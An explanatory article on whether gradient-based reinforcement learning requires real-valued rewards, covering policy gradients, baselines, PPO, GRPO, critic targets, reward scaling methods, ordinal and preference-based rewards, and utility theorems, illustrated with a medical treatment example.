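# Does gradient-based reinforcement learning need real-valued rewards?

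## Rewards, policies and learning by gradient

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Unlike in supervised learning, where every training example comes with the right answer, the agent receives only a reward, a signal of how well it acted. The reward is nearly always a real number, and the agent's task is to collect as much of it as possible on average. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robots and language models.

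Learning algorithms add up the numerical reward over time, average it over random outcomes, and use it to adjust a neural network. Many goals aren't expressed as numbers, though, and it isn't obvious which of these steps would fail without a numerical reward.

### The loop

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. Murphy, in *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), writes a step as (s, a, r, s′), for state, action, reward and next state. In a hospital, the state might be a patient's test results, the action a dose, and the reward a grade for the outcome.

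The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions. Here it is a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each action, π(a | s; θ). The network's parameters, θ, are real numbers, sometimes billions of them, and learning means adjusting them.

An episode is one run of the loop, from a starting state to an end point such as the patient's discharge. It produces the sequence s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, and so on to the final state. Two episodes under the same policy can differ, because the policy picks actions at random and the environment usually involves some chance too.

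The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, G = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … . Most algorithms shrink the later terms by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . The discount keeps the sum finite when an episode never ends, so long as γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also makes early rewards count for more, and with γ at 0 only the next reward counts. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99 and the agent earns a single reward of 1 on reaching its goal. The reward counts as 0.86 if the agent gets there in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so arriving sooner gives a slightly higher return.

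The return from a single episode depends partly on chance, so it is poor evidence of how good a policy is. The usual objective is therefore the expected return, J(θ) = E[G], which is the average return over all the episodes the policy could produce, weighted by their probabilities. Training searches for the θ that maximizes J. Computing J requires adding rewards within each episode and averaging returns across episodes, and neither operation is defined for rewards that can't be added.

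### Two treatments

Suppose an agent has to choose between two treatments for a patient, after which the episode ends. The safe treatment always leaves the patient unchanged. The risky one either cures the patient or makes them worse, with equal probability.

Researchers call a one-step problem like this a bandit, after the slot machine, and Murphy lists clinical trials among its applications. With only one step, the return is the reward and there is no discounting, but the reward still depends on chance.

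Suppose a doctor grades the outcomes 0 for worse, 1 for unchanged and 3 for cured. The safe treatment then earns 1 every time, and the risky one earns 1.5 on average. If the policy picks the risky treatment with probability p, its expected return is J = 1·(1 − p) + 1.5·p = 1 + 0.5p. With these grades, the best policy always picks the risky treatment.

### Climbing J

Gradient ascent finds that policy in small steps. The gradient of J is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, each giving how fast J rises as that parameter increases. The algorithm changes each parameter in proportion to its slope, θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where the learning rate α sets the step size. For example, a policy with a single parameter θ can pick the risky treatment with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which lies between 0 and 1 for any real θ. At θ = 0, the policy picks the risky treatment half the time, J is 1.25 and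 the slope is 0.5·p·(1 − p) = 0.125. One step with α = 1 moves θ to 0.125, which raises p to about 0.531 and J to about 1.266, and further steps push p towards 1. A real agent isn't given the risky treatment's success rate, so it has to estimate the slope from sampled episodes. Murphy warns that these estimates can vary so much that learning becomes slow.

Backpropagation computes the slope of a deep network's loss with respect to each of its weights. The loss is one real number that measures how far the network's output is from what the designer wants. Backpropagation starts from the loss and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule to multiply local slopes. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input, 1, by a weight of 2 and then by a weight of 3, so it outputs 6. If the target is 5 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is (6 − 5)² = 1 and its slope with respect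 to the output is 2 × (6 − 5) = 2. The second weight multiplies a value of 2, so the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is 2 × 2 = 4. The first weight's effect on the output is multiplied by 3, so the slope for that weight is 2 × 3 = 6. Both slopes are positive, so lowering both weights a little reduces the loss. A single backward pass computes the slope for every weight, which is why the method remains practical for networks with billions of weights.

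Backpropagation differentiates a real-valued loss with respect to real-valued parameters, so the operations between them must be differentiable. It does not require a reward. The usual policy-gradient method multiplies a gradient by a numerical reward and does not differentiate the reward itself.

### Forms a reward can take

The doctor in the example might decline to grade the patients 0, 1 and 3, and there are other ways to grade them.

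| Form of reward | What the doctor reports |
|---|---|
| A number | Worse is 0, unchanged is 1, cured is 3. |
| A tier (ordinal reward) | Cured is the top tier, unchanged the middle, worse the bottom. The distance between tiers has no meaning. |
| A comparison (pairwise preference) | Patient A did better than patient B. |
| Success or failure at the end only (a sparse reward, if the treatment takes many steps) | 1 if the patient leaves cured, 0 if not, and nothing along the way that tells good steps from bad. |
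| A pair (vector-valued reward) | Health and cost arrive separately, for example a health grade of 3 and a bill of 9,000 euros. |
| A strict priority (lexicographic preference) | Death is worse than any amount of discomfort. |

The last row needs a patient who can die, so there "worse" has to include death.

In some fields, rewards are naturally numerical. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) gives finance as an example, and adds that experts in other fields may write numerical rewards by hand without considering alternatives, since most algorithms require them. Handwritten rewards are common in medicine. In *Optimal Fractionation Scheduling for Radiotherapy Treatments with Reinforcement Learning*, an agent chooses a daily radiation dose of 1 to 4 gray for a simulated tumour. Its reward is the number of cancer cells killed, minus five times the number of healthy cells killed, all divided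 by 100,000, minus the dose divided by 400. Killing one healthy cell therefore cancels the reward for killing five cancer cells, and the penalty for a 4-gray dose cancels the reward for killing 1,000. These weights are design choices. Another designer could defend different ones, and the agent might well learn a different treatment.

*A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making in response-adaptive radiotherapy (ARCliDS)* combines two probabilities into one reward. It multiplies the probability of controlling the tumour by one minus the probability of complications in healthy tissue. A treatment with 80% tumour control and 40% complications scores 0.48, and so does one with 60% and 20%, although a patient could easily prefer one to the other. (The system also adds bonuses for meeting clinical goals, but these two treatments would earn the same bonus.) *Augmented Patient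 Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead takes the weights on two outcomes from each patient's answers to a questionnaire. The patient has a better claim to decide how to trade one outcome against the other, but the result is still a weighted sum.

Comparisons avoid the exchange rate, or at least postpone it. A doctor who can't say whether a cure is worth 3 or 30 can often say which of two patients fared better. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2017) that tiers always yield comparisons, since anything in a higher tier beats anything in a lower one, but that the tiers can't be recovered from comparisons alone. However, *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) notes that explicit preference labels are expensive and hard to obtain at scale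 in clinics.

A different problem arises when preventing a patient's death takes priority over everything else. The obvious reward for a death is then minus infinity, but Wirth and colleagues observe that this breaks standard algorithms, so designers pick an arbitrary finite penalty. Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019), object that enough cured patients can then offset a dead one and leave the average reward positive. Alexander, in *The Archimedean trap* (2020), traces the difficulty to the real number system.

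### Three questions about numbers

It is tempting to look at these cases and conclude that reinforcement learning either does or doesn't need real-valued rewards. That conclusion would run three questions together:

1. Does backpropagation need a numerical reward?
2. Does the objective need one?
3. Do methods designed for numerical rewards still work without one?

Backpropagation needs a numerical loss, but a designer can construct one from rewards that aren't numbers. Zap and colleagues did so with reward tiers that have no magnitudes. They modified Q-learning, which normally estimates the expected return of each action, so that their network predicts how often each action leads to each tier. These frequencies are real numbers, so the network can learn them by gradient steps. Gradient-based learning therefore doesn't require numerical rewards, although the same paper reasonably counts "efficient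 gradient computation" among their advantages.

The objective J requires more than ranked tiers, because it adds rewards and averages them, and "cured" plus "worse" has no value if the two are only tiers. In the treatment example, the doctor may be sure that cured is better than unchanged and unchanged is better than worse, but still not have decided which treatment is better. That depends on whether an even chance of cured or worse is better than a certain outcome of unchanged.

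The formal account of reinforcement learning requires real-valued rewards before any neural network or gradient is involved. It starts from the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, formalises this with a function from observations and actions to the real numbers, and a rule that ranks policies by their expected (possibly discounted) sums of reward. It defines a policy as any rule that maps what has happened so far to probabilities of actions, so a lookup table or a person choosing by coin toss would qualify. The paper then asks which preferences fit this form, building on a classical theorem about when expected numerical utility can represent a ranking of gambles. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points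 out that the form excludes goals whose outcomes resist comparison or share no common measure.

Whether existing methods still work is an engineering question that depends on how much an engineer has to replace. Sometimes very little has to change. Wirth and colleagues describe algorithms that fit a numerical utility function to an expert's comparisons and then often pass it to a conventional reward-based learner, which runs as before. Zap and colleagues had to change more. They replaced every estimated value in Q-learning with a distribution over tiers, which needed its own rule for choosing between actions. Their version performed about as well as the numerical one on a number of standard test problems. This is encouraging, but similar scores on small benchmarks don't show that the two versions would choose the same treatment for a patient.

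Sparse rewards often come up in the same discussions, but they pose a different problem. If a cure earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the rewards are real numbers, so they can be added and averaged, J is well defined, and backpropagation has a loss to differentiate. The difficulty is that the agent rarely receives any reward other than 0. If the risky treatment cured one patient in ten thousand instead of one in two, about 99% of batches of 100 patients would contain no cure. Every reward in those batches would be 0, so the simplest form of policy gradient would estimate a slope of zero and leave the policy unchanged.

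Designers usually respond by adding more numerical rewards. *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* does this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where survival is known only at the end of a hospital stay. On the advice of clinicians, its reward function uses the estimated log odds of dying in hospital as a penalty at every time step. If the estimate is good, the agent can learn from it well before discharge.

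## How a reward enters the gradient

The usual way to estimate the slope of J from samples is the score-function estimator. Reinforcement learning researchers call it REINFORCE, after an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992, but *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) traces the idea to several groups in the 1960s, including one that was designing stable nuclear reactors.

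### Deriving the estimator

Take a problem with one step, where the policy picks action a with probability π(a; θ) and the action earns R(a). The expected return is

J(θ) = Σₐ π(a; θ) R(a).

Only the probabilities depend on θ, so the gradient is

∇J = Σₐ R(a) ∇π(a; θ).

This sum runs over every action, including those the agent has never tried. To estimate it from samples, the agent needs an average in which each action counts in proportion to how often the policy picks it. The derivative of a logarithm provides one. Since ∇log π = ∇π / π, we can replace ∇π with π ∇log π:

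∇J = Σₐ π(a; θ) R(a) ∇log π(a; θ) = E[R(a) ∇log π(a; θ)].

The agent can sample actions, multiply each reward by the gradient of that action's log-probability, and average the results. This gradient, ∇log π, is called the score. It points in the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled action more likely, and backpropagation computes it from the policy network alone.

Longer episodes add one more step. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms have zero gradient because they don't contain θ. As Murphy shows, this leaves

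∇J = E[G · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)],

where G is the return of the whole episode. The agent therefore doesn't need a model of how patients respond to treatment. Murphy also drops from each action's weight the rewards that came before it. An action can't affect the past, so those rewards add noise and contribute nothing on average.

### What the formula requires of the reward

The derivation never differentiates R. The reward only multiplies a gradient computed from the policy network, so it can come from a black box. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* notes that the estimator uses only the final value of the function being optimised, and so works with discrete functions, simulators and physical systems. The reward could also be a doctor's grade or a game score. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) states that the probabilities must vary continuously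 with the parameters, but need not vary continuously with the outcome.

The estimator can also fail if changing the policy's parameters changes which outcomes are possible. The 2019 survey gives an example in which x is uniformly distributed between 0 and θ, and the reward is x. The average reward is θ/2, so the true slope is 1/2, but the estimator gives −1/2. Raising θ makes new outcomes possible, and an average over the old outcomes misses them. Most neural-network policies avoid this problem because they give every action some probability from the start.

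The algorithm must be able to multiply a vector of real numbers by the reward, add the products across samples, and divide the total by the number of samples. Ranked tiers don't support these operations, whether or not the algorithm uses backpropagation.

### A two-action example

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions using one parameter for each. A softmax converts the parameters into probabilities:

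π(1) = e^θ₁ / (e^θ₁ + e^θ₂).

The score for θ₁ is 1 − π(1) when the agent picks action 1 and −π(1) when it picks action 2. If the two parameters are equal, each action has probability 0.5, so the score is 0.5 for action 1 and −0.5 for action 2.

Suppose action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 2 earns 0. A sample of action 1 contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 to the estimate, and a sample of action 2 contributes 0. The average is 0.25, which is the true slope. The table shows the effect of the designer changing the rewards.

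| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Estimate from one sample of action 1 | Estimate from one sample of action 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 and 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 101 and 100 | 50.5 | −50 | 0.25 |
| 101 and 100, minus 100.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Multiplying the rewards by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the gradient, and therefore the algorithm's step, ten times as long. If the doctor in the treatment example graded outcomes 0, 10 and 30 instead of 0, 1 and 3, the first gradient step would raise the probability of the risky treatment from 0.5 to about 0.78 instead of 0.53.

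Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the average gradient, but it makes each sample much noisier. Every sample now produces a large update towards whichever action the agent picked, even the worse one, and the small difference between the actions only shows up after a lot of averaging. The standard deviation of one sample rises from 0.25 to 50.25, so the agent would need about 40,000 times as many samples to get the same precision as before.

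### Baselines and advantages

The last row of the table shows the standard remedy. Before multiplying by the score, the algorithm subtracts a baseline b from the reward. This doesn't change the average gradient, because the action probabilities always sum to 1 and their gradients therefore sum to 0:

E[b ∇log π] = b Σₐ ∇π(a; θ) = b ∇1 = 0.

In this example a baseline of 100.5, the average reward, removes the noise completely because there are just two actions, equally likely and with fixed rewards. In realistic problems a baseline only reduces the noise.

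*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* gives another explanation of why adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected gradient. The expected gradient equals the covariance between the reward and the score, and a covariance stays the same when a constant is added to one of its variables. So the expected gradient depends only on differences between rewards.

With many states, a single baseline is a poor fit, since an average result for a healthy patient may be an excellent one for a sick patient. The usual choice is the value function V(s), the expected return from state s under the current policy. If Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in that state, the difference is the advantage:

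A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

In the example with rewards of 101 and 100, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. An algorithm that uses a second network to predict values is called an actor-critic method, with the policy as the actor and the value network as the critic.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove the unit of reward, so the same advantage is 100 times as large in cents as in euros. The scale of advantages can also drift during training. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) attributes this drift to policy changes, the reward structure and critic errors, and warns that large advantages cause overly aggressive updates while small ones slow learning. Many implementations therefore normalise advantages as well.

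### Clipping in PPO

The basic estimator needs fresh samples after every step, because a step changes the policy that the average refers to. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, takes several steps on one batch. It corrects for the changing policy by weighting each sample with a ratio

ρ = π(a | s; θ) / π(a | s; θ_old),

where θ_old are the parameters that produced the batch. For each sampled action, PPO maximises

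min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where clip moves any ratio outside the given range to the nearest end. At the first step ρ is 1, and the gradient of ρA is A ∇log π, the same as in REINFORCE. The clipping takes effect later. Suppose an action had probability 0.5 when the agent collected the batch, and ε is 0.2. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops increasing once the probability passes 0.6, so the gradient from that sample is zero from there on. If the advantage is negative, the gradient disappears below 0.4.

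Clipping protects only partly against a badly scaled reward. Inside the clipping range, the gradient is still proportional to A, and a single large step can overshoot the boundary before clipping has any effect.

### Standardised rewards in GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024, removes the unit of reward altogether. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores them, and computes the advantage of answer i as

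Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) writes out the full objective, which inserts this advantage into PPO's clipped formula. Every token (roughly, every word fragment) in an answer gets the same advantage. The group mean acts as the baseline, so there is no critic to train or store. The standardised advantage and the clipped loss don't have to go together: *OR Else* (2026) keeps GRPO's advantage and replaces the loss.

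Suppose a designer rescales every reward by a positive number c and shifts it by d, so that r becomes cr + d. The mean becomes c·mean(r) + d and the standard deviation becomes c·std(r). The new advantage is

(crᵢ + d − c·mean(r) − d) / (c·std(r)) = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

which is the old advantage. Four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and so do four answers with rewards 101, 101, 100 and 100.

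The invariance is only approximate in implementations that add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards in a group are the same. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) includes this constant in its formula. If the constant is 0.0001, rewards of 1 and 0 in equal numbers still produce advantages very close to 1 and −1, but rewards of 0.0001 and 0 in equal numbers produce advantages of about 0.33 and −0.33.

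GRPO also doesn't reduce rewards to a ranking. Three outcomes graded 0, 1 and 3 get advantages of about −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34. If the doctor decides that a cure is worth 30 instead, they become −0.74, −0.67 and 1.41, and the middle outcome is now almost as bad as the worst. The order hasn't changed, but the relative sizes of the gaps have, and GRPO uses those. (An algorithm that replaced rewards with ranks would ignore this change too.)

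Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives each prompt its own scale. If four of eight answers are correct, with rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, each correct answer has an advantage of 1. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.5 and 0.875, so the division gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers fail or nearly all succeed. The update therefore doesn't follow the gradient of the average reward across prompts. Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, drops the division for this reason. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) objects that dropping it gives less weight to prompts with only a few correct answers, which could be especially useful to learn from. Without the division, the update also depends on the unit of reward again.

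Standardisation works outside language models too. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that positive rescaling and shifts of the reward don't affect a standard policy gradient if the algorithm normalises the returns from each round of training. The proof assumes that a shift of b per step adds the same total to every return. That is reasonable for episodes of equal length, but if an agent can prolong an episode, such as a patient's hospital stay, adding 1 to each step's reward gives it an incentive to do so.

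Normalising with running averages is less reliable. *K-Score* (2026) notes that it becomes a problem when the reward distribution changes during training, which happens constantly as the policy improves. GRPO avoids this problem because it computes its statistics from the current group.

### Rewards as regression targets

A critic has to learn its values from somewhere, and the usual method is temporal-difference learning. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm forms the target

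y = r + γV(s′)

and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (V(s) − y)². It treats y as a fixed number, so the gradient passes through the prediction V(s) and never through the reward. Q-learning, which does without a separate policy network, uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′) as its target, where the maximum is over the next action a′.

Suppose the critic values a patient's current state at 2. The patient earns a reward of 1 and moves to a state the critic values at 3, and γ is 0.9. The target y is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the critic's prediction was 1.7 too low. This error, y − V(s), is also an estimate of the advantage, and the actor-critic algorithm A2C uses it to weight the score. The estimate is less noisy than one based on the full return, but it includes any mistake in the critic's value for the next state.

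The target adds a reward to a discounted prediction, so Zap and colleagues had to rebuild Q-learning for ranked tiers. This addition also makes the critic sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If the designer multiplies rewards by 1,000 and the critic's predictions haven't yet adjusted, the error in the example rises from 1.7 to about 1,001, which makes the gradient nearly 600 times as large.

### Differentiating the critic or the reward

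Some methods do differentiate a function that represents the reward. Suppose the action is a dose a = θ + ε, where ε is random noise, and the reward is −(a − 2)², which is highest at a dose of 2. Once the noise is drawn, the reward is an ordinary function of θ with slope −2(a − 2). If θ is 1 and the noise is 0.5, the dose is 1.5 and the slope is 1, so the agent should raise the dose. This slope is called a pathwise gradient because the chain rule is applied along the path from the parameter through the action to the reward.

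For the same sample, the score-function estimator gives a worse answer. With standard normal noise, the score equals ε, so the estimate is −0.25 × 0.5 = −0.125, which points towards a lower dose. The estimator is right on average, but a single numerical reward doesn't contain the information that a pathwise gradient uses, which is how the reward would change if the dose were slightly different.

That information requires a smooth reward. Suppose the agent earns 1 for any dose of at least 2 and 0 otherwise. The slope is zero at every dose except 2, where it doesn't exist, so the pathwise estimate is zero for practically every sample. Yet raising θ makes a reward more likely. The true slope of J at θ = 1 is about 0.24, and the score-function estimate equals this slope on average. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* states that the pathwise estimate needs a function that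 is continuous and has a derivative almost everywhere, and the step reward isn't continuous.

If an engineer has a differentiable simulator, the gradient can pass through the simulated dynamics and the reward function. Otherwise, a critic can supply the smooth function. Murphy describes the deterministic policy gradient, in which the policy outputs one action a = μ(s; θ) and the algorithm computes

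∇J = E[∇μ(s; θ) ∇ₐQ(s, a)],

evaluated at the action the policy picks. The first factor is how the action changes with the parameters, and the second is how the predicted return changes with the action. The actions must be continuous, since we can't take a derivative with respect to a choice between surgery and medication. The critic learns from temporal-difference targets, so the environment's reward can still be a black box. But it has to be a number, and the critic has to fit a useful slope through the numbers it has seen, which may be hard if the real reward changes in jumps.

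Pathwise gradients are often less noisy than score-function gradients, but not always. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* compares the estimators on several simple functions. On quadratics, the score-function estimator is generally the noisiest. As an exponential function becomes more sharply peaked, the pathwise estimator gets noisier, while the score-function estimator can get less noisy. Researchers are still trying to make pathwise gradients work for more problems, including discrete choices, as in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026).

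### Coping with the scale of rewards

An engineer who trains one agent on many tasks can't tune the step size to each task's unit of reward. DQN, the deep Q-learning system that DeepMind trained on Atari games in the 2010s, replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This kept the regression targets in a manageable range but changed the goal. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet scores 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but DQN received a reward of 1 for either.

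PopArt, which Hado van Hasselt and colleagues proposed in 2016, preserves differences in reward size. It tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the critic's targets and trains the critic on each target y normalized to (y − μ)/σ. Changing μ or σ would otherwise alter the predictions the critic has already learned, so PopArt also adjusts the weights of the critic's last layer to keep its predictions in the original units the same.

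*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) tested A2C with and without PopArt on Catch, a small game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means optimal play.

| Rewards multiplied by | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

Rescaling the rewards alone made a nearly perfect agent useless. PopArt fixed the problem for large rewards but didn't help with small ones. A plausible reason is that A2C usually also includes a bonus for keeping the policy random, to encourage exploration. If rewards shrink by a factor of 1,000 and the bonus doesn't, the bonus can outweigh them. The effect depends on the game, though. On a simplified version of Breakout, plain A2C kept 77% of its performance with rewards divided by 100 and 92% with rewards multiplied by 100.

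DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, report that it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. One of the changes that made this possible is a function that compresses large numbers:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1).

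DreamerV3's symlog function maps 1 to 0.69, 1,000 to 6.91 and −1,000 to −6.91. Unlike DQN's clipping, it preserves the order of rewards and can be inverted. According to *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024), DreamerV3 also rescales returns so that a fixed bonus for randomness works across tasks, which addresses the problem A2C may have had with small rewards.

DreamerV3 combines this with learning numbers by classification. The designer divides the range of possible values into bins, and the network outputs a probability for each. A target that falls between two bins becomes a two-hot vector, which divides a weight of 1 between those two bins. With bins at 0 and 1, a target of 0.69 puts 0.31 on the first and 0.69 on the second. The loss is the cross-entropy between the target weights w and the predicted probabilities p. Luo gives its gradient with respect to the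 network's output for bin j as pⱼ − wⱼ, times a constant. Both terms lie between 0 and 1, so a huge reward can't produce the huge gradient at the output that it would with squared error.

Compression can distort averages, though. Disco103, an update rule that researchers found by automated search, uses a different compressing function, based on a square root. It averages the bins on the compressed scale and then converts the result back. This recovers the right number when the target is a single fixed value, but not when returns vary. If the return is 0 or 1,000 with equal probability, the average is 500, but the best prediction on the compressed scale converts back to about 273. A policy that relied on this critic would choose a certain 300 over the gamble, so a change made for numerical stability can alter which action is rated best. Converting each bin back to the original scale before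 averaging largely avoids the problem.

There is fairly good evidence that classification helps. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) tested an agent called Simulus on Atari games, simulated control tasks and Craftax, a grid-based survival game. In its ablations, which remove one component at a time, predicting rewards and returns by classification significantly improved performance. That result concerns how well agents learn from a limited number of samples, not how well they tolerate different reward scales. In Luo's tests on Catch at the normal scale, versions of Disco103 with and without compression all scored at least 0.997.

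Compressing the rewards also doesn't balance the reward loss against a network's other losses. *HarmonyDream* (2023) found that on visually demanding robot tasks, DreamerV3's loss for predicting rewards was still about a hundredth of its loss for predicting observations, so the world model could use most of its capacity on image details irrelevant to the task. HarmonyDream adjusts the balance during training, which further improved DreamerV3.

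Disco103 handles some of the scaling itself, using an internal memory that persists between updates. On Catch, it scored at least 0.8 with rewards multiplied by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, that range shrank to between 1 and 1,000. On a simplified version of Freeway, however, Disco103 kept only about 15% of its performance when rewards were a tenth of their normal size, even with its memory intact.

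A designer can sometimes improve training by choosing a better unit for the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trains an agent to adjust a setting of an evolutionary search algorithm while it runs. Dividing the rewards by the problem size raised the rate at which training found good policies from 0.05 to 0.29 on problems of size 100. The gain was large for DDQN, a variant of DQN, and negligible for PPO. Even with rescaling, the best policies came from the early phases of training, and performance diverged later.

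## What real numbers add to a ranking of outcomes

In the treatment example, the doctor ranks cured above unchanged and unchanged above worse. Two sets of scores can both match that ranking and still lead to different choices of treatment.

| Worse | Unchanged | Cured | Safe treatment | Risky treatment, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The risky treatment is better under the scores in the top row, and the safe one is better under those in the bottom row. An algorithm that receives only the ranking cannot determine which row is right.

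The difficulty is that the same treatment can lead to different outcomes by chance. If each treatment had only one possible outcome, the doctor could pick the treatment whose outcome ranked higher, and any scores that preserved the ranking would lead to the same choice.

A ranking settles some choices even when chance is involved. Suppose a third treatment cures 60% of patients and leaves 40% worse. It beats the risky treatment under every set of scores that fits the ranking, because it moves 10% of patients from worse to cured. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance. Neither of the original treatments dominates the other, since the safe one never harms patients and the risky one sometimes cures them.

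Uncertainty about which situation will come up causes the same problem. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves this with two policies that differ on only two prompts, with each policy giving the better answer to one of them. Two people can agree about which answers are better and still disagree about which policy is better overall, because they care about the prompts to different degrees. Their comparisons are identical, so any method that learns from them alone must return the same policy for both, and one person would have preferred the other policy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) agrees that comparisons can't identify exactly which option maximises welfare. It adds that a policy learned from comparisons may still come reasonably close, although there is a limit to what any learning rule can guarantee when each annotator makes only one comparison.

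### Measuring preferences with gambles

The doctor can supply the missing information without grading any outcome. Suppose we offer a choice between leaving the patient unchanged and a gamble that cures the patient with probability 50% and otherwise makes them worse. The doctor declines. At 75% the doctor accepts, so we try 62.5%, and keep halving the range in this way. Ten questions narrow the break-even point to within a tenth of a percentage point. If it is 60%, "unchanged" has a utility of 0.6 on a scale where "worse" is 0 and "cured" is 1.

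Bowling and colleagues use a similar search to construct a reward function from preferences. The doctor only says which option is better, so every answer is ordinal. The magnitudes come from comparing gambles as well as outcomes.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such a scale exists. Call a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery, and write A ≽ B if A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B if they are equally good. Their theorem uses four axioms:

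- Completeness: for any two lotteries, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The doctor may be indifferent but must have a view.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: for any lottery C and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. If a patient might need surgery before the doctor can choose a drug, that possibility has no bearing on which drug is better.
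- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some p for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. The search for a break-even point always has something to find.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a real-valued utility function u such that (1) A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and (2) the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

In the proof, continuity gives every outcome a break-even probability. Independence then lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble between the best outcome and the worst. Every lottery therefore reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, equal to the average of its outcomes' break-even probabilities. If a doctor's break-even probability for an unchanged patient is 0.6, the safe treatment is as good as a 60% chance of a cure, while the risky one offers only 50%.

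The utility function is unique only up to scale and shift, so au + b represents the same preferences as u for any positive a and any b. Grades of 0, 1 and 3 therefore mean the same as 10, 20 and 40, but grades of 0, 1 and 30 mean something else, because the break-even chance of a cure falls from one in three to one in thirty. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) notes that a value such as 4.3 has no meaning on its own. The meaning lies in the ratio between two differences, such as the gap between worse and unchanged divided by the gap between worse and cured.

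### From utilities to rewards

The theorem assigns a utility to a whole episode, while a reinforcement learning agent usually receives rewards during the episode. Bowling and colleagues point out that the four axioms already guarantee a reward for each step. After a history h, the reward for the next step t can be the change in utility, u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t is h followed by t. Computing this reward may require remembering the whole history, but most algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

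For a Markov reward to exist, preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A mean that step t happens and then A follows. The axiom requires, for every step t and any A and B,

1/(1 + γ) (t·A) + γ/(1 + γ) B ~ 1/(1 + γ) (t·B) + γ/(1 + γ) A,

where γ lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on t. This looks odd because it is a statement about size written entirely in terms of preferences. In utilities it becomes

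u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(u(A) − u(B)).

Adding the same step before A and B may shrink the difference between them, but doesn't change it in any other way. For example, say γ is 1, the step is a day of tests, and a doctor thinks a good recovery and a bad one are equally likely. The doctor then doesn't mind whether the tests come before the good recovery or before the bad one.

The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

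u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

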